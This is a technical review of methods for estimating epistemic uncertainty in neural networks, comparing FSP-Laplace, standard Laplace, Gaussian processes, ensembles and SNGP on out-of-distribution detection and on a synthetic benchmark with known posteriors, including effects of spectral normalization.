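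Using unlabeled images is reasonable because they are often available, and real images cover the likely inputs better than random pixels do. But the user who chooses them supplies knowledge about likely outliers, and the results should be credited to that knowledge as well as to the kernel. A fairer baseline would be a weight-decay network trained to give every class equal probability on the same KMNIST images, with and without a standard Laplace approximation. It would also help to test on several OOD datasets that differ from the context images to varying degrees. If the context images came from CIFAR-100, for instance, a test on other CIFAR-100 images would mostly show whether the training had worked.

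### Rotated images

In another test, Cinquin and colleagues rotated the MNIST and FashionMNIST test images by increasing angles and tracked the predictive entropy. With FSP-Laplace, the entropy was low at small angles and rose with the angle. Standard Laplace, FVI and the sparse GP showed the same pattern, so this test is no reason to prefer any of the four methods.

Rotating an image also doesn't always make it unfamiliar. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a 0 or an 8 hardly changes. A confident prediction for such an image can be appropriate, so even an ideal method wouldn't always assign the highest entropy to the largest rotation.

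### Tabular data

The tabular test avoids two problems of the image test. Cinquin and colleagues trained regression networks on the 11 tabular datasets and used data about songs, with the same number of features, as OOD inputs. The context points came from a box around the training data, so FSP-Laplace had no related dataset to learn from. The score was the variance of the prediction across ten posterior samples. Each network also had a single noise level for all inputs, which means that aleatoric uncertainty could not affect the ranking. The accuracy of the best-fitting threshold was:

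| Dataset | FSP-Laplace | Standard Laplace | FVI | GP | Sparse GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.754 | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| Concrete | 0.914 | 0.859 | 0.585 | 0.878 | 0.854 |
| Energy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Kin8nm | 0.626 | 0.609 | 0.593 | – | 0.645 |
| Naval | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Power | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.686 | – | 0.777 |
| Protein | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.857 | – | 0.967 |
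| Wine | 0.591 | 0.763 | 0.541 | 0.812 | 0.680 |
| Yacht | 0.973 | 0.851 | 0.594 | 0.842 | 0.651 |
| Wave | 0.912 | 0.810 | 0.861 | – | 0.513 |
| Denmark | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.634 | – | 0.626 |
| Mean rank | 1.82 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 1.60 | 2.18 |

FSP-Laplace detected out-of-distribution inputs more accurately than standard Laplace on five datasets, less accurately on four, and equally well on two. Their average accuracies were almost identical, at 0.850 and 0.848. Some individual differences were large. For example, FSP-Laplace led by 0.12 on the yacht data but trailed by 0.17 on the wine data. Its lead of 0.10 on the wave data is uncertain because its standard error there was 0.076.

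FVI was never better than FSP-Laplace and was often much worse. Both methods used GP priors and the same distribution of context points, so FSP-Laplace seems to have derived a more useful variance from the prior. The exact GP had the best mean rank, but that rank covers only five datasets.

A variance estimated from ten samples is noisy, with a relative standard error of about 47% for a Gaussian. This noise makes it harder to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. The linearized network's variance has an exact formula, so both Laplace methods could probably have scored somewhat higher by using it.

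The results show that replacing the weight prior with a generic GP prior doesn't reliably improve OOD detection. As in the tabular prediction tests, all the kernels were generic, so the experiments don't establish how well a kernel based on real prior knowledge would work.

### Larger image models and other scores

Evidence on larger models comes from work on standard Laplace. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three ways to turn posterior samples into an epistemic uncertainty score. Each averages a quantity over the samples, where p is one sample's list of class probabilities and p̄ is the average list:

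- Mutual information averages the KL divergence between p and p̄.
- The squared-difference score averages the squared differences between p and p̄, summed over the classes.
- The zero-one score averages the highest probability in p minus the probability that p gives to the top class of p̄. It is zero if all samples have the same top class.

The three scores can disagree even for two samples and two classes. In each row below, the two samples differ by 0.3 in the probability of the first class:

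| Probability of the first class in the two samples | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Squared difference | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

Entropy is highest in the last row, while mutual information is highest in the first row because one sample there is nearly certain and the other isn't. The squared-difference score is the same in all three rows. The zero-one score is nonzero only in the last row, where the samples disagree about which class is more likely.

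Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They also took two pretrained models: an EfficientNet, another convolutional network, for ImageNet's large collection of photographs, and a vision transformer for Food101, which contains pictures of 101 dishes. To each they applied last-layer Laplace with KFAC and drew 20 samples per prediction. For comparison, they used dropout, which randomly switches off units before the final layer and treats the varying outputs as samples. AUROC was:

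| Training data | OOD inputs | Laplace, mutual information | Laplace, squared difference | Laplace, zero-one | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.876 |
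| ImageNet | Places | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Food101 | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Food101 | Places | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Food101 | House numbers | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.971 |

Mutual information was the best of the three scores in every row. With this score, Laplace beat dropout every time, though by only 0.002 for ImageNet and Places. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks was slightly better than Laplace on two of the three OOD datasets and slightly worse on the third.

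The choice of score sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. On ImageNet versus ImageNet-O (images from other classes, chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers), switching from the zero-one score to mutual information raised Laplace's AUROC by 0.111, while switching from dropout to Laplace raised AUROC by 0.078. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information works well because the logarithmic loss behind it penalizes overconfident predictions. They did not test total entropy here, so their results don't show whether Cinquin and colleagues would have done better with mutual information.

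Detection also depends on the network and the kind of OOD input. The vision transformer, which learned from a very broad image collection before it was adapted to food, separates food from house numbers almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, last-layer Laplace reached 0.865 here, while Kristiadi and colleagues reported 0.964 for the same pair of datasets in 2020. Their network and training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the posterior. Hofman and colleagues warn that AUROC depends on the shift between the datasets as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure, and that mutual information may not be best for every shift.

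None of these experiments used a function-space prior. The published image tests of FSP-Laplace use only small grayscale pictures. Color photographs have many more pixels, so random context points would cover even less of the relevant input space, and the choice of context images would probably matter more.

### A class missing from the training data

Inputs from a completely different dataset are often easy to recognize. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, tested a subtler case. They sorted the classes of MNIST and FashionMNIST into two broad groups per dataset, such as clothes for the upper and lower body. They then removed one original class, such as bags, from the training data and gave another, such as trousers, random labels. A useful uncertainty estimate should be high for both, because the model never saw the first class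 in training and saw only random labels for the second.

They used two variances that closely resemble the Laplace variance. The simpler one estimates how much a prediction would change if the training inputs stayed the same but the label noise were drawn again. In a weight direction where the data contribute a precision g and the prior contributes τ, the two formulas are:

standard Laplace: 1/(g + τ)

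label-noise variance: g/(g + τ)²

The label-noise variance and the Laplace variance nearly agree when g is much larger than τ. Where the data provide no information, g is zero and the label-noise variance is zero instead of the prior's 1/τ, so it omits the part of the Laplace uncertainty that comes from the prior alone. In the three-weight model with τ = 1, this lowers the variance at x = 3 from 2.08 to 0.96.

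The other estimate, which Nodet and George call HeC3, also measures how the prediction would change with different training inputs. It gives more weight to training examples that the network would predict badly if they were left out, so it responds to locally noisy labels. The AUROC for finding test images from the altered classes was:

| Dataset | Altered class | Label-noise variance | HeC3 | HeC3 divided by label-noise variance |
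|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Missing | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| FashionMNIST | Random labels | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Missing | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | Random labels | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Both estimates detected the missing class better than chance, but much less reliably than the best methods separate clothing from digits. The results varied a lot across the five runs, with a spread of 0.19 for the label-noise variance on the missing FashionMNIST class. The altered classes changed from run to run, and some are probably much harder to detect than others.

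On MNIST, the label-noise variance detected the class with random labels at least as well as the missing class. A high variance can therefore mean either that the model lacks examples or that it was trained on many contradictory ones. The ratio of the two estimates is more informative, since it identified the randomly labeled class almost perfectly.

Nodet and George then added the missing class to the training data and continued training. The label-noise variance computed beforehand predicted which test images would change from misclassified to correctly classified, with an AUROC of 0.80 on MNIST and 0.63 on FashionMNIST. HeC3 reached 0.81 and 0.68. This is a more direct check than detecting inputs from another dataset, because it tests whether more data corrects the predictions that the method marks as uncertain.

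## Comparison with known epistemic uncertainty

OOD detection is a popular test of epistemic uncertainty because it requires only two datasets. A direct test requires knowing how uncertain a model should be at each input given its training data. This is unknown for real data but can be computed for synthetic data. Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark this way and included both standard Laplace and FSP-Laplace.

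### Whether OOD detection measures epistemic uncertainty

The argument for using OOD detection as a test has four steps:

1. Epistemic uncertainty at an input is high if the functions that remain plausible after training disagree there.
2. The plausible functions disagree at OOD inputs and agree at ordinary ones.
3. A correct estimate is therefore higher at OOD inputs.
4. Of two methods, the one that separates the two kinds of input better thus has the better estimate.

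Step 1 is close to a definition. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) disputes step 2 with the example of a model class that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data.

Accurate prior knowledge can also make OOD detection worse. In the river example, the periodic kernel gave a standard deviation of only 0.07 degrees at hour 101, far outside the log. If the temperature repeats every two hours, this low value is correct, and a perfect method would not flag hour 101 as unusual. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this trade-off between generalization and high uncertainty on OOD inputs is general.

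*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) gives the example of a linear classifier, which can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its class boundary. Suppose the logit is wx, and w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The standard deviation of the predicted probability is about 0.04 at x = 1 but only 0.002 at x = 10, because nearly all plausible values of w give a probability close to 1 there. The standard deviation of the logit grows from 0.2 to 2, so this claim holds for scores based on probabilities but not for scores based on logits.

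*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs remain OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues applied last-layer Laplace to image features from a ResNet-18 and trained it to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the MAP network's performance.

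However, shrinking the uncertainty doesn't by itself reduce AUROC. In the two-weight model w₀ + w₁x with τ = 1, taking a hundred times as many readings at −1, 0 and 1 reduces the variance from 0.19 to 0.002 at x = 1 and from 1.08 to 0.012 at x = 3, so x = 3 still ranks higher. Li and colleagues scored images by the highest class probability, which depends less on the posterior as the posterior contracts. More readings also don't always eliminate the uncertainty. In the three-weight model with a possible bend at x = 2, no number of readings at −1, 0 and 1 can bring the variance at x = 3 below 1.

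*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) challenges step 4. The score that detects the most OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ordinary inputs at x. This ratio depends only on where inputs occur, not on the outcomes y, so it can't measure how well the data determine the function.

Paplhám and colleagues also compared the two criteria in practice. They used CIFAR-10H, for which about fifty people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and took the shares of their votes as the true class probabilities. This allowed them to compute a network's regret, its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. For example, if 90% of people see a cat and 10% a dog, and the network gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the regret under the logarithmic loss is

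0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

One study ranked fourteen methods, including last-layer Laplace, by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret, and then by OOD detection. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs and 0.04 with less similar images. The regret ranking was stable across training seeds, with a correlation of 0.93.

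The strength of the disagreement varies with the loss function and dataset. With other loss functions, the correlation on CIFAR-10H was between 0.22 and 0.53, and on a dataset of faces with age estimates the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A correlation across only fourteen methods has a standard error of almost 0.3. The criteria therefore probably agree to some extent, but not enough to use one in place of the other.

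### Three definitions of the true value

Regret compares a network with a single true function, but there are other ways to define the true epistemic uncertainty. For regression with squared error, let ŷ(x) be the network's prediction and f*(x) the function that generated the data. Let m(x) be the posterior mean under the correct prior, which is the average of all functions f that remain plausible, weighted by their probability. Wizgall and colleagues compare three targets:

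| Target | Definition at input x |
|---|---|
| Posterior variance | Average of (f(x) − m(x))² over the plausible functions |
| Excess risk against the true function | (ŷ(x) − f*(x))² |
| Posterior excess risk | Average of (ŷ(x) − f(x))² over the plausible functions |

Since f(x) − m(x) averages to zero, multiplying out the last square gives

posterior excess risk = posterior variance + (ŷ(x) − m(x))²

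Wizgall and colleagues call the added term the deployment gap. It measures how far the network's prediction is from the best prediction the data allow.

In the river example, the RBF kernel with a length scale of four hours gave a standard deviation of 0.19 degrees at hour 5, so the posterior variance is 0.036. If the network predicts 0.2 degrees more than the posterior mean and the river was exactly that warm, the excess risk against the true function is zero, although nobody could have known from the data that the prediction was right. The posterior excess risk is 0.036 + 0.2² = 0.076.

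Wizgall and colleagues prefer posterior excess risk because each of the other targets can be misleadingly low. Posterior variance does not reflect how badly the network fits, and excess risk against a single function can be zero by chance. Chance also limits how well any method can score on excess risk against a single function. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian, the network predicts its mean, and the method reports its variance exactly. If the logarithm of this variance has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, its correlation with the logarithm of the actual squared error is only 0.41. A weak correlation with the true error therefore does not prove that an estimate is bad.

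Posterior variance and posterior excess risk depend on the correct prior, which is unknown outside synthetic tasks. The prior can even determine what counts as epistemic. If it contains only functions that assign one definite class to each input, aleatoric uncertainty is zero by definition.

None of the three targets directly measures how much a new label would improve the model. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label next in a collection of image datasets. For networks trained on one label per image, accuracy averaged over labeling rounds was typically 4% lower than with random choices.

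The Laplace covariance J(x)Λ⁻¹J(x)ᵀ estimates the posterior variance. It gives the spread of the linearized network under the method's own prior, and equals the true posterior variance only if that prior and the noise model are correct and the linearization is accurate. It doesn't include the deployment gap. With a correct GP prior, FSP-Laplace can reduce this gap because training pulls the prediction toward the posterior mean, but its error bars don't account for any remaining gap.

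To measure the error from the approximation itself, Grünefeld and colleagues compared Laplace variances for small models with the posterior variance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The rank correlation was 0.97 on a nonlinear regression problem with one input. In two-class problems, it was 0.99 for a linear classifier but 0.70 and 0.46 for small networks on two nonlinear tasks. In simple regression, an unsuitable prior is therefore probably a bigger problem than the Gaussian approximation.

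### A benchmark with a known posterior

Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, which have between 4 and 21 input variables, and replaced the outcomes. They generated each task as follows:

1. Draw a function at random from a known prior.
2. Choose between 336 and 4,771 training inputs, depending on the dataset, and add noise of known variance to the function's values there.
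3. Condition the same prior on these noisy readings, and draw 1,000 functions from the posterior.
4. Compute the three targets from these draws at up to 1,500 other inputs.

The posterior is correct because step 3 uses the prior that generated the function. As a check, the true function was inside the posterior's 90% interval at about 90% of the test inputs.

The comparison used three families of priors: GPs with a different kernel for each dataset, sums of 200 decision trees (which produce functions with jumps), and small neural networks with random weights. It combined these with four noise patterns and two ways of choosing training inputs. One covered the whole input distribution, and the other left out the fifth of inputs farthest from the center. This makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 conditions, each with ten random seeds.

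The score is the rank correlation between a method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty and the true value across test inputs. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates. Hyperparameter tuning used only the likelihood of held-out outcomes, which depends on total uncertainty and not on how it is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

Correlations with posterior excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across the 17 methods. The same three methods did best under all three families of priors: an exact GP, a variational GP that models how the noise varies, and the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which is a network with an approximate GP as its last layer. Standard Laplace and FSP-Laplace did worse than SNGP. The worst two were evidential networks, which directly output the parameters of a distribution over predictions, and a method that trains a second network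 to predict the first one's errors.

All methods tracked posterior variance more closely than posterior excess risk, and they correlated weakly with the error against the true function. This is expected because their estimates measure spread and leave out the deployment gap.

Methods tended to rank higher when the true function came from a prior like their own. The tree-based methods gained about four places on functions built from trees, while the GP-based and neural methods gained less than one place on functions from priors like their own. The exact GP stayed in the top three even on functions with jumps, which its kernel describes poorly.

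### How closely the two kinds of uncertainty should be related

Earlier work often treated a strong correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates as evidence that it had failed to separate them. But the true values are also correlated, since noisy readings determine the function less precisely. In this benchmark, the true noise variance and the posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the result excess entanglement:

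| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, relative to posterior variance | Excess, relative to posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Laplace | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.42 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

Both Laplace methods have almost exactly the right correlation if posterior variance is the target. They look too entangled relative to posterior excess risk, because that target includes the deployment gap and is less closely related to the noise. The choice of prior made almost no difference here.

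A correct correlation doesn't show that either estimate is correct, and the methods with the least excess entanglement didn't track the true values best. For the evidential network, the problem is the formula, which divides the aleatoric estimate by another network output to get the epistemic one. A boosted-tree method that uses the same formula had a correlation of 1.00.

### Red and white wine

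Wizgall and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare an OOD test with the true epistemic uncertainty. They took models trained on the white-wine inputs and checked whether their epistemic estimates separated 1,500 red wines from 1,500 held-out white ones. All wines are described by the same eleven chemical measurements.

Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, so distance alone can identify them. The Mahalanobis distance to the training data, which accounts for the variables' scales and correlations, had an AUROC of 0.982. For a harder test, they selected red and white wines with the same distribution of distances, which left about 134 of each:

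| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.950 | 0.497 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| True posterior variance (GP tasks only) | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

FSP-Laplace did better than standard Laplace in both tests, although their 95% intervals overlap in each. Neither method did better than the distance alone. On the matched wines, FSP-Laplace was at chance level and standard Laplace was below it, so standard Laplace tended to assign less uncertainty to red wines than to white ones.

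The last two rows support the argument about density ratios. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine, which can approximate the ratio, separated the matched wines with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with only 0.643 for the true posterior variance. The median variance was somewhat higher for the matched red wines, at 1.36 times that of the white ones, but many white wines had equally high variance. A method with an AUROC of 0.9 on this test would therefore detect OOD inputs better than a perfect epistemic estimate would, even though it measured epistemic uncertainty less accurately.

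The ensemble had the highest AUROC of any method on the matched wines, but the variational GP, with an AUROC of only 0.534, tracked the true posterior variance more closely. After removing the effect of distance, the rank correlation with the true variance was 0.90 for the variational GP and 0.37 for the ensemble. The ensemble reproduced the overall rise in uncertainty for red wines, while the variational GP reproduced the differences among white wines.

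On all wines, the OOD ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.78 with their benchmark ranking by posterior excess risk, but after matching, the correlation fell to 0.28. An OOD test can thus rank methods correctly if both OOD status and epistemic uncertainty mostly depend on distance from the data. However, these results come from one pair of datasets, and the matched sample is small.

Adding the aleatoric estimate to the score reduced FSP-Laplace's AUROC on all wines from 0.950 to 0.619. Scores that combine both kinds of uncertainty, such as the entropy in the image tests, can therefore hide a useful epistemic estimate.

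### Feature collapse

Both Laplace methods in this benchmark treat only the last layer as uncertain, which makes them vulnerable to feature collapse, where the earlier layers map very different inputs to the same features. Li and colleagues give an example with a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. This training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

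If the two-weight model uses the feature min(x, 1) instead of the input x, its fit to the data does not change, because the feature equals x at the readings −1, 0 and 1. But the feature stays at 1 for all larger x, so x = 1 and x = 3 have the same feature value. The variance at x = 3 therefore falls from 1.08 to 0.19, the same as at x = 1.

A function-space prior on the last layer can't fix this, because the last layer receives the same features for x = 1 and x = 3. Every sampled function therefore has the same value at both inputs, whatever the kernel. An ensemble has an advantage because each network learns its own features, and the networks may not all collapse in the same way.

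Spectral normalization aims to prevent feature collapse. It limits how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If s is the largest factor by which a weight matrix W can lengthen a vector, the method replaces W with

W × min(1, c/s)

for a chosen limit c. This helps in residual networks, where each block adds a correction g(h) to its input h. If g changes by at most L times the change in h, for some L below 1, the distance between two inputs after the addition is at least 1 − L times the distance before it. The block can't map two different inputs to the same point.

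This guarantee doesn't strictly hold for the benchmark's networks. They apply a ReLU after the addition, which can erase differences, and the search for c allowed values up to 3, which is too large to keep L below 1. Wizgall and colleagues therefore measured how well the networks preserved distances by computing the rank correlation between distances in input space and in feature space for the closest quarter of all sampled input pairs.

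They retrained eight neural methods with spectral normalization. To check whether any gain was just due to stronger regularization, they also trained versions with strong weight decay. The changes relative to the original networks were:

| Method and change | Correlation with posterior excess risk | Correlation with posterior variance | Distance preservation | Prediction error (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
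| Standard Laplace, spectral normalization | +0.103 | +0.077 | +0.172 | 0.48 |
| Standard Laplace, strong weight decay | +0.049 | +0.033 | +0.021 | 0.70 |
| FSP-Laplace, spectral normalization | +0.108 | +0.092 | +0.155 | 0.38 |
| FSP-Laplace, strong weight decay | +0.046 | +0.041 | −0.013 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble, spectral normalization | +0.002 | −0.021 | +0.179 | 0.78 |

All four methods that compute epistemic uncertainty from one network's features improved by 0.10 to 0.11 on posterior excess risk. Strong weight decay gave at most about half that improvement. The ensemble's networks also preserved distances better, but the ensemble's uncertainty estimate did not improve, since it comes from disagreement between networks.

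Part of the gain on posterior excess risk could come from a change in the target. Spectral normalization cut prediction errors by roughly half or more, which shrinks the deployment gap and brings the target closer to the posterior variance that Laplace methods estimate. But the posterior variance doesn't depend on the network, and the correlation with it also rose, by 0.08 and 0.09 for the two Laplace methods.

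Better preservation of distances seems to explain this improvement. For both Laplace methods, the correlation with posterior variance tended to increase more on tasks where preservation increased more, even after accounting for changes in accuracy. Deeper networks preserved distances less well to begin with and gained more. The networks in this study had at most four residual blocks, so the effect could be larger in deeper ones. But the evidence on depth is only correlational, because the hyperparameter search chose each network's depth.

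Spectral normalization also removed FSP-Laplace's lead on the wine data. With it, standard Laplace reached an AUROC of 0.982 on all wines and 0.580 on the matched ones, compared with 0.976 and 0.539 for FSP-Laplace. The last layer's input features therefore mattered at least as much as the prior on that layer.

### What the benchmark tests about function-space priors

This benchmark uses a restricted, last-layer version of FSP-Laplace. Cinquin and colleagues linearize the network in all its weights, which provides many more features for building functions. The last-layer version has at most 512 features and a constant, and any collapse in the earlier layers limits it directly.

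Its kernel was also the same for every task, a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 plus a linear kernel, both with amplitude and length scale 1 on standardized inputs. With nine independent input variables, two random inputs are typically about 4.2 units apart, and the Matérn part gives them a correlation of only 0.005. The linear part has an average prior variance of 9, and the Matérn part has a variance of 1. Functions drawn from the prior are therefore mostly steep linear trends, with deviations that are nearly uncorrelated between inputs, while the standardized outcomes have a variance of only 1. Real input variables are usually correlated, which brings points closer together, but a kernel with fixed scales can't suit both tasks with 4 input variables and tasks with 21.

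Standard Laplace, by contrast, set its prior precision for each task by marginal likelihood. The exact GP, which was among the best methods, used a kernel similar to FSP-Laplace's but fitted a separate length scale for each input variable. Its success suggests that a generic prior on functions can work well once its scales fit the data.

The context points also handicapped FSP-Laplace, because each training step enforced the prior only at 64 training inputs. The prior therefore had no direct influence on the network in regions without data, where it matters most. The covariance calculation used 256 other points from a Halton sequence in a box around the training inputs, but these are too few to cover a nine-dimensional space densely. The networks also used ReLUs, whose kinks have an infinite RKHS norm under a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. The large drop in prediction error from spectral normalization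 is another sign that the GP penalty was not regularizing these networks effectively.

All tasks were regression tasks, so the benchmark provides no evidence about classification, which accounts for FSP-Laplace's best OOD results.

None of the tasks gave FSP-Laplace knowledge about the function it had to learn, although providing such knowledge is the main purpose of a function-space prior. The GP tasks would allow a direct test because the kernel that generated each function is known. One could give FSP-Laplace that kernel, place context points throughout the input region, and treat all weights as uncertain. Because the prior would then be correct, any remaining difference from the true posterior variance would come from the network and the approximations.
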